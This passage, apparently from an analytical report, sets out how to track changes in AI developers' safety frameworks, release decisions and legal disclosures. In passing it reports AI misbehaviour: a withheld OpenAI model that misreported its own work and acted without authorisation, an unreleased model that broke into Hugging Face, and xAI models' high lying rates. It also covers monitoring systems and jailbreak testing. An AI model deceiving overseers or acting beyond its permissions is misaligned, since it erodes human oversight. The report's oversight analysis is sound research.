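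**OpenAI.** The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes its focus as the safeguards that future, more capable models will need. One of the twelve items in its changelog discloses OpenAI's competitor clause. None of them mentions what happened to an earlier promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" when releasing models. In the new version, Zhu found only a clause allowing third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion.

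The changelog also omitted a new footnote, under which a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That may be sensible for a compressed copy, which is unlikely to gain dangerous abilities. Whether it is sensible for a fine-tuned model depends on the data, because further training on biology could push the model over a threshold that the original was below.

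In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model crossed a threshold for AI research if it "can or has been used" to make progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. Version 3.0 removed the example of doubling and the dates, and compares progress with "historical rates" instead. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu codes the change as a weakening because the threshold no longer includes a number. Version 3.0 also dropped the word "can", which may weaken the threshold more. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

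Meta's old framework had the heading "Do not release" for models at its high risk threshold. The April 2026 version has "Deploy with mitigations" instead, and allows external deployment if there is strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta discloses this change plainly in the changelog entry that Zhu quotes, but gives no reason there, so a coder would leave the reasons column blank.

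**xAI.** Until June 2026, xAI's framework required that a model be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of how often models lie, as a condition for deployment. The June version replaced this with unquantified "risk acceptance criteria" for each risk, including a margin of security. xAI published no explanation. A model that lied 60% of the time would have failed the old condition, but nobody outside xAI can tell whether it would fail the new one. The old limit was very lax, so xAI might now be applying a stricter one. Zhu codes the change as weakened, though a coder could defend "cannot tell" under the stricter rule used for Heron's policy.

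### How far to trust the counts

These examples show that the most serious weakness of Zhu's figures is that they count every change equally. Microsoft's switch from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve counts as one weakening, and so does Anthropic's removal of its pause. Meta's revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones, but one of the weakenings replaced a ban on release with conditional permission.

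An observer could deal with this by choosing a short list of crucial commitments, such as those that halt training or release, before reading the new version. In Zhu's results by category, changes to what a developer must do after a bad test result were silent 53% of the time on the strict reading, compared with 78% for governance changes. Silent changes may therefore be less common among the most important commitments, although Zhu did not test the difference.

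The weakening share also leaves out the 173 additions, which Zhu did not classify as tightening or loosening. If every one tightened a standard, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes rather than 75%. That assumption is surely too generous, because Zhu counts both a new "may consider" and a new "must" as additions. Still, the 75% covers only changes to existing commitments, so it can't show whether whole frameworks became weaker. Someone building a regular measure should code the direction of additions too.

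Both silence rates depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose Heron's developer loosens its rules on the length, frequency and staffing of red-team tests, and its changelog mentions only the length. A coder who treats these rules as one commitment would record one announced change, while a coder who treats them as three would record one announced change and two silent ones. When Zhu counted by section of the document instead of by commitment, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Comparisons over time therefore need to use the same unit, and a single figure is hard to interpret unless its unit is reported.

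A Claude model did the first round of coding under Zhu's codebook. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 rows and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45, which changed one. Claude then coded everything three more times and disagreed with enough of the codes that Zhu re-examined 249 rows. This and a further review lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% because many changes were recoded from silent to partially announced.

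The line between announced and partially announced remained hard to draw. Two versions of Claude had closely matched Zhu on which changes were material, but on this three-way choice their agreement with Zhu was only 0.59 and 0.60 for the same fifty items, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were still close to Zhu's, at 52% and 55% against 58%, so on this evidence the strict rate is the safer of the two to use.

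Zhu had no second human coder and relied on models for these checks. All of the models came from Anthropic, whose two revisions contain 165 of the 392 changes with an account. If Claude models tend to read Anthropic's prose charitably, comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it. The results show no obvious sign of favour, since Anthropic's revisions have some of the highest weakening shares in the corpus (82% and 93%), but nobody knows what a different coder would have found. Zhu has published the codebook and the sample, so a few people or another company's model could check this with little effort.

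The evidence that developers announce weakenings less clearly than strengthenings is also weaker than its p-value of 0.022 suggests. The test treats the changes as independent, but one person may have written the whole changelog for a revision. Zhu discounts the same test for this reason when comparing forms of account. Still, the gap has the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, though in some of them it depends on very few cases, such as OpenAI's two strengthenings.

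### Other ways of tracking the text

The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs a monitor called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Gallagher says it also tracks violations of those policies. Watchtower can alert an archivist to a new file before the old one disappears. But a log of edits doesn't record how many commitments stayed the same, so it can't show what share of commitments changed. Gallagher's essay also argues that rules written by companies will converge on the weakest ones, and researchers would do better to use Watchtower's dated edits and draw their own conclusions.

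Two developers revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring the twelve. The researchers listed the changes, including Google DeepMind's lost doubling, and examined how they affected the scores. Unlike counting changes, scoring both versions against a fixed set of weighted criteria can make an important commitment count for more than a minor one. But it misses changes to anything outside the criteria. An observer with enough time should do both, counting all the changes and then checking whether the important ones changed the score.

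### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

Comparing versions of a framework cannot show a change until the developer publishes the new text, and in OpenAI's case the wait has been long. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

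According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because the existing one, written largely in 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. That may be true of the framework's thresholds, but by Zhu's count the April 2025 revision had already materially changed 32 of the original 41 commitments, and had weakened, removed or relocated 30 of them.

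OpenAI changed its practice before the new text appeared. Constantin describes a monitoring system that samples every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The system increases the computing needed by about 20%, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. In November OpenAI added that it had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development.

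The new framework took longer to arrive. On 10 November, the safety page of OpenAI's newsroom listed nine posts since 7 October, none of them a revised Preparedness Framework. On 30 November the company published an essay, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, proposing standards for the whole industry. The standards would limit how far superintelligent systems may surpass people and require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. The essay doesn't revise OpenAI's own rules, so a coder should file it with the developer's public statements and leave the record of the framework's text unchanged.

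When the rewrite appears, the coder should compare it with the April 2025 text. The coder should also check the separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, in case commitments have moved there. If the new version requires the monitoring that began in August, that will count as a tightening of the text in the month of publication, although the practice is older.

Matching the thresholds could be harder. The November essay favours basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, whereas the current framework bases them on the harm a model could help someone do. The two measures have no common unit, so the coder would have to apply both versions to the same model. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI says it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, would be a good first test.

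## Recording releases, delays and restrictions

An observer needs a dated record of what the developer did with each model, with one row for each deployment decision, because comparing framework texts won't show when a developer applies the same wording more loosely. The record should draw on the developer's own pages wherever possible, and the observer should archive those pages because developers revise them. For example, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later changed the section on whether the model behaves as intended.

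### The fields of the record

One model usually needs several rows. Heron's developer released it first to staff, then to two hundred vetted companies, then to the public, and could have decided differently at each step. The row for the vetted companies might look like this.

| Field | Entry for Heron | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Decided 1 March, disclosed 4 March | Keeping only the date of the announcement |
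| Model | Heron, final version | Treating a new mode or a retrained copy as the same model |
| Developer's risk class | Above the biology threshold | Merging "reached" with "could not rule out" |
| Decision | Limited access for 200 companies | Writing "released" |
| Made by | The developer | Crediting a developer with a government's order |
| Safeguards | Two filters that block 99 of 100 attacks | Listing safeguards without their results |
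| Outside testing | One laboratory, near-final version, filters on | Writing only "yes" |
| Days allowed for testing | 21 | Entering hours of work instead |
| Framework clause cited | Blocking rate for models above the threshold | Supplying a clause the developer never named |
| Departure from the framework | None alleged | Settling a dispute inside the field |

Information will be missing for many cells, and the coder should write "not disclosed" in them rather than "no". The last field records who alleged a departure and how the developer replied. The coder's own verdict goes in a separate column, so that someone who disagrees with it can still use the record.

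### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's cyber benchmarks, which no earlier model had done. The record of this release should therefore list the risk class as "High, as a precaution".

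OpenAI released the model only partially. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it for everyday programming, while OpenAI held back full API access and limited riskier cyber uses to a programme for vetted professionals. The system card describes a looser restriction on those uses. Any logged-in user had access to the riskier functions by default, under monitoring, and had to verify their identity only if they used them often. A researcher who coded the decision from the press report alone would have recorded it as stricter than it was.

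The departure field is harder to fill. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber ability, in case a model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

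Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

The system card contains mixed evidence on autonomy. OpenAI concedes that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy, but it credits the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" when discussing simulated attacks on a network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security laboratory, tested its ability to plan multi-stage attacks. OpenAI's finding is therefore open to doubt, but nobody has refuted it.

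The right entry is "alleged by the Midas Project, disputed by OpenAI". The coder should also note that OpenAI published its narrower reading of the clause together with the release. If OpenAI had published it a month earlier, outsiders could have judged the reading without knowing which model depended on it. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation under the state law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Fortune reported that in July, after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards. The rows for the release and the July incident should refer to each other.

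### Reused evaluations and a missed threshold

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, which showed no reason to hold the update back.

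Seven days later the company launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a separate model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. This is plausible, but the case doesn't depend on it, because Google's promise concerns performance and the jump in scores could trigger it whichever model Deep Think was using. It is unclear whether a new mode counts as an update, and how much of the jump came from the mode's longer reasoning. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer than one with Gemini 3 Pro. The testing field should read "earlier evaluations reused, further ones claimed but unpublished".

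The xAI case is easier to classify because it involves a number. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. One week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models do. That seems right about the risk, but how to classify the release depends on whether the framework already exempted coding models or xAI created the exception that week.

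xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the share of lies. A coder should confirm such a figure on the developer's own model card, since the opposite reading would turn a pass into a failure.

### Restrictions by a developer and by a government

The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic kept the model from the public and restricted access to it under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*. This restriction is easy to record, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic had become stricter. The company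 had never had a model with such abilities before, so nobody knows what it would have done with one under its earlier rules.

In June 2026 Anthropic released two successors: Claude Fable 5 for general users, with stricter protections, and Claude Mythos 5 for advanced coding, research and cybersecurity. Days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. It couldn't verify nationality in real time, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*.

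This case needs two rows, one for the government's decision to suspend access for foreign nationals and one for Anthropic's decision to extend the suspension to everyone else, which it made because it had no narrower way to comply. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic objected, saying nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak (a method of getting round a model's safeguards). Without the "made by" field, the record would show only a company withdrawing its newest models within days of launch, which would look like remarkable caution.

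*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Some American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate government approval. The Future of Life Institute notes that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, so an observer should expect to record more such entries.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

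In August 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyber abilities. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so the delay should be recorded as the developer's decision. OpenAI also restricted the model internally, requiring its strictest security for any work involving Astra and leaving a significant number of those workloads paused until it had moved them to better-protected systems. Internal restrictions like these rarely become public, and they should have their own row.

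OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) classes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" cyber level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and gave the model first to a limited set of organisations. It reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. Because the public received only part of what OpenAI had built, the decision field needs one entry for the model and another for its cyber functions.

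On 28 September OpenAI said it would hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also more inclined to act without authorisation. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

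Zeff, writing for the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1, while the Associated Press story carried by NPR says OpenAI delayed it. OpenAI's statement of 18 November also describes a postponement, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use the day before, which leaves little reason ever to release GPT-6.1. A coder can record the model as "withheld" and count the days since its planned launch in October, which avoids having to choose between "scrapped" and "delayed".

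The empty clause field matters more. Jain justified the decision by the model's behaviour, not by a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and "the bar" has no published value. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have cleared it, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra did. OpenAI may have raised its standard or applied an old one to a worse model. Comparable test results for all three versions would help a lot in determining which.

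### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that news outlets described in different ways. According to the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January for its next model, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the delay as a pause in the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a broader pause, covering the general release of new advanced models.

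A delay in training belongs on a separate sheet because it is not a deployment decision, though it will probably postpone one. The same sheet should include OpenAI's halt to training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, described in unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A pause in general releases belongs in the main record. Lotz (2026) also mentions paused launches in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but neither she nor Scripps News names a model, so the entry should stay provisional until Anthropic specifies which models it is holding back.

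Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule for internal use. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants the industry to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Outsiders could check compliance if Anthropic published the dates when each model finished training and when it was first used for such research.

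The main entries up to the start of December 2026 are as follows.

| Date | Model | Decision | Made by | Reason or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Released | xAI | Above the honesty threshold; xAI says it did not apply |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Released | xAI | One point inside the threshold |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Released in part, full API access held back | OpenAI | High cyber risk as a precaution; departure disputed |
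| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Update released | Google | Earlier evaluations reused; departure alleged |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access | Anthropic | Cyber abilities |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspended for foreign nationals | US government | National security |
| 12 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Suspended for everyone else | Anthropic | To comply with the order |
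| 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Restored | Anthropic | Government lifted its restrictions |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Delayed, internal use restricted | OpenAI | Possible Critical cyber risk |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Released in stages, cyber functions limited | OpenAI | Critical cyber risk |
| 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld | OpenAI | Dishonesty and unauthorised actions |
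| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Released for professional use | OpenAI | – |
| 30 November 2026 | New advanced models, unnamed | General release paused | Anthropic | Safety and security |

### Outside tests and the time allowed for them

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both claims could be true, since automation can cut some testing from weeks to hours. But it helps least with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, and outside testers need time to find those.

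Later documents describe testing in more detail but don't show whether the time allowed for it has returned to its earlier length. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports 3,526 hours of attacks on one safeguard, an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours on manual attacks. It doesn't state how many days any outside body had access to the model.

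Days of access are a better measure of testing than hours of work, because they limit every team in the same way and are therefore easier to compare. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones, an average of one every 229 hours. The institute needed about ten hours to build one that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI notes that the more skilled groups succeeded faster. A hundred hours of testing could therefore mean a thorough search by one team and almost nothing by another.

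The version tested matters as well. The hired testers attacked the monitor while it was guarding two earlier models, GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI thinks using GPT-5.3-Codex instead would probably not have changed the results much. Irregular and Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex itself. Recording all of this work only as "tested by outsiders" would leave out these differences.

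It would also hide how the developer responded to the tests. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its hired testers found should not block the release, and that it would fix the weaknesses afterwards. It argued that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that its account monitoring could still catch people who used them. That is a reasonable argument for several layers of protection, but it also means the release did not depend on the results of outside testing. The record should include what the testers found and whether the developer changed anything before launch.

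Surveys can fill some of these gaps. The Future of Life Institute asks companies six questions about external testing before deployment, and five of the nine companies it graded in summer 2026 returned its survey. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral didn't, so the answers are missing mainly for companies with low grades.

### Turning the record into rates

A list of famous cases can't yield a rate. Three of the releases in the table above involve an alleged departure from the developer's framework, but they are in the table largely because of the allegation. To calculate a rate, an observer must list every model a developer released in a period, using the developer's index of system cards and its product announcements, and fill in a row for each.

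**outside-testing rate = releases in a risk class that outsiders tested first ÷ all releases in that class**

Suppose a developer made twelve releases above its cyber threshold in a year. Outsiders tested seven of them before release and did not test two, and the developer disclosed nothing about the other three. The share that outsiders tested before release is then between 7 in 12 (58%) and 10 in 12 (83%). The observer should publish this range, because dropping the undisclosed cases would give 7 in 9 (78%) and, as with missing changelogs, reward the developer for not disclosing.

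The same table can give the share of releases in each class that the developer restricted, the median number of days testers had, and the share of releases with a departure. Admitted and disputed departures should be counted separately, because otherwise developers would look less compliant if a watchdog filed more complaints.

As with Egret and Heron, more dangerous models can lead to more restrictions under an unchanged rule, so the observer should calculate rates within each risk class. Suppose a developer makes ten releases a year. In the first year, two models are above the risk threshold and it restricts both. In the second year, six are above it and it restricts five. The developer looks far more cautious because the share of all releases under restriction rises from 20% to 50%, but the share among models above the threshold falls from 100% to 83%, and one dangerous model is on general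 release. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex are a real case of a more dangerous model leading to more restrictions under an unchanged rule, since OpenAI's earlier models had fallen short of the High cyber class.

Developers assign risk classes themselves and have reasons to choose a lower one. Caution can also push classifications too high. If a developer starts classing models as High whenever it can't rule that level out, the class will include more models that pose less risk and need fewer restrictions, and the restriction rate may fall because the developer has become more careful. Recording "reached" and "could not rule out" separately guards against this, but it makes the groups smaller. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, it was the only model the company had placed at the Critical cyber level. A rate based on one model can only be 0% or 100%, so counts should always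 accompany percentages.

### The models nobody hears about

Developers rarely disclose the models they withhold, so outsiders can't calculate the most obvious measure of caution, the share of finished models that a developer refuses to release. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it wasn't sure the model was safe. A record based on public releases at the time would not have included that decision.

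By November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable and harder to control than anything on the market, and that some might never be released, according to Exame. The companies confirmed specific delays but not a general halt to releases. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't assess the danger independently while the models' properties remain secret. Sometimes a result reveals that an unreleased model exists. Exame mentions a mathematician who worked on a proof with a research version of Claude that wasn't available to the public.

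When the total number of withheld models is unknown, a change in openness can look like a change in caution. Suppose a developer withholds five models one year and discloses one of them, then withholds three the next year and discloses all three. The public count of withheld models rises from one to three, while the true count falls from five to three. OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra might reflect a stricter standard or only a greater willingness to talk about such decisions, and it's impossible to tell which from the announcement alone.

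Observers can limit errors from undisclosed decisions in two ways. They can rely on rates calculated from released models, such as the outside-testing rate, because the denominators are mostly public. They can also record the date of each decision separately from the date it was disclosed. If developers disclose many delays a year or more late, the latest year will always appear to have too few, and observers can leave it out of comparisons until the late disclosures arrive. A complete count would require developers to report, at least to a regulator, every model that finished training and what happened to it.

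### Scores just under the limit

A numerical threshold gives developers a target, and results can bunch on the permitted side of it. Grok 4.1 Thinking's measured rate of lying was 49%, against a limit of 50%. A single score isn't enough to establish bunching, and this one isn't a clear pass either. If the test had a thousand questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could well be above 50%. To be fairly sure of staying under the limit, a developer would need to require a score of about 47% or lower.

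To detect bunching, an observer needs many scores measured against the same kind of limit. It is better to compare neighbouring score bands on the permitted side of the limit than to compare the number of models just below it with the number just above, because a developer that obeys its rule withholds the models just above, and outsiders never see their scores. If the limit is 50%, and nine released models score between 45% and 50% but only two between 40% and 45%, something is probably pulling results towards the limit.

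A score that exactly meets the required threshold may have an innocent explanation. Heron's developer added a filter, tested again and stopped once it blocked exactly 99% of attacks, as its rule required. But a developer can also raise the score without improving the model, perhaps by training on similar questions or rerunning the test until it gets a lucky result. A second test of the same property, which the developer has not trained against, can help distinguish these cases, because a real improvement should raise the score on both tests. To show any reruns, the record should include the number of times the developer ran the official test and every result, alongside the published score.

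## Using legally required and voluntary disclosures

The record of releases rarely shows how a developer uses its models internally or why it judged a risk acceptable. Some developers must now write much of this down, though often only for officials. The main texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is optional. It helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but there are other ways to do so. Signatories report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

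| Disclosure | Series it could yield | How often | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework and justifications | Commitments tightened or loosened, with reasons | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Everyone |
| California: release report | Use of outside evaluators, restrictions, assessment results | With each new or substantially modified model | Everyone, apart from redactions |
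| California: internal-use summary | Assessed risk from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | State officials who need to know |
| California: incident report | Serious incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | State officials; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 |
| EU: framework | Changes to risk tiers, forecasts of reaching the next tier | Assessed at least every 12 months | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
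| EU: model report | Reasons for release, safety margins, role of outside evaluators | At launch, then usually every six months for top models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary |

### California's SB 53

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the review of safeguards before a release or extensive internal use. But the law doesn't specify how strict any of this must be, and according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. The disclosures are therefore more reliable for tracking one developer over time than for comparing two developers in the same year.

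A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the published text more informative, because the developer now has something to lose by ignoring it, but it also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". Observers can look for that substitution in the first revisions after January 2026.

The 30-day justifications may omit some changes because the developer decides which changes are material and, as Zhu points out, the law doesn't define a "material modification". A year with no justifications might mean that nothing changed or that the developer considered its changes minor. Only a comparison of the old and new texts can show which.

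The release reports are more useful for recording deployment decisions, because they must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though not how many days the evaluators had. A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Observers can count these descriptions. If Heron's developer redacted nothing about outside testing for three releases and then redacted the results for the fourth, observers would have reason to ask why.

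The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally doesn't require a release report. Developers' quarterly summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services do cover internal use. They would probably be the best evidence on the subject, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. A developer can also choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the Office, so even officials may receive reports at uneven intervals. The duty covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that does less assessment has less to report.

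Incident counts are weaker evidence of deployment standards. A careful developer can have an incident through bad luck, and the legal definition of an incident is narrow. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Office may also accept reporting under an equivalent federal rule, even one that sends no reports to California. If several developers switched to such a rule, California's yearly total could fall even if the number of incidents did not.

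### The EU Code of Practice

The Code requires more explanation than SB 53. Every framework update must have a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, and the AI Office must receive the unredacted text within five business days. Zhu notes that the Office could already use these documents to calculate the silent revision rate for every signatory.

EU frameworks also contain forecasts. For each main risk, the developer must set measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Suppose Heron's developer forecasts in January that it will reach the next biology tier in two years, but reaches it that August. One miss could be bad luck, but if the developer keeps reaching tiers early, its safeguards may not be ready in time, since it presumably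 planned them around the forecasts.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least once a year and record any failures to follow them, with reasons. These records would be the most direct measure of departures over time. But the notification rule covers only the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the assessments. Developers also have a reason to call a departure a matter of interpretation, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, so the records would give a minimum count, and researchers would still need to count disputed cases separately.

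The model report is the closest thing to a record of the deployment decision. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to carry out its risk process whenever they make major deployment decisions. In the report, developers must justify accepting the risks, give the safety margins, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. They must also explain how they made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

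Safety margins could be a good measure to track over time, as long as the observer separates the margin a developer requires from the margin its model has. Suppose Heron's developer requires a margin of at least two, meaning that Heron's filters could fail twice as often as measured before the risk became unacceptable. Heron has a margin of four at launch and three after six months, perhaps because attackers improved. The model has become riskier, but the standard hasn't changed. If the developer then lowered the required margin to one and a half, it would be loosening its standard, even if Heron still had a margin of three.

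Counting reports would be misleading, because a missing report may be allowed under the rules. One report can cover several models, and a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. With the Office's agreement, a developer can also submit a full report up to 15 business days late if it submits, without delay, an interim version that gives its reasons for release.

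The public sees much less, because under the text hosted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code also doesn't cover every major developer. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, and PPC Land (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed to the Code while Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainties. Meta still has duties under the AI Act, but a data series built from the Code's reports would initially exclude it.

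### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Observers should at first keep data reported under it separate from California's, because differences in who must report or what counts as an incident could make the same developer look better in one state than the other. Once both states have covered the same developers for a year, observers can check how closely the figures agree.

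Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. Unlike published texts, audits could provide an outsider's finding on whether the developer did what it promised. For measuring change, the auditors' consistency matters more than their severity. If one auditor counts three failures in 2028 and a stricter one counts six in 2029, nobody can tell whether the developer got worse. Having both auditors assess the same year once would help a great deal. Even yearly audits can't show a change until the second round.

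### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and said it would use the document to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy, describing what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

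This division is sensible because a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal might stop publishing such goals, and a separate voluntary document lets it keep publishing them. But an observer can no longer find the company's standard in one place, and a commitment can move from one document to the other with different wording and legal force.

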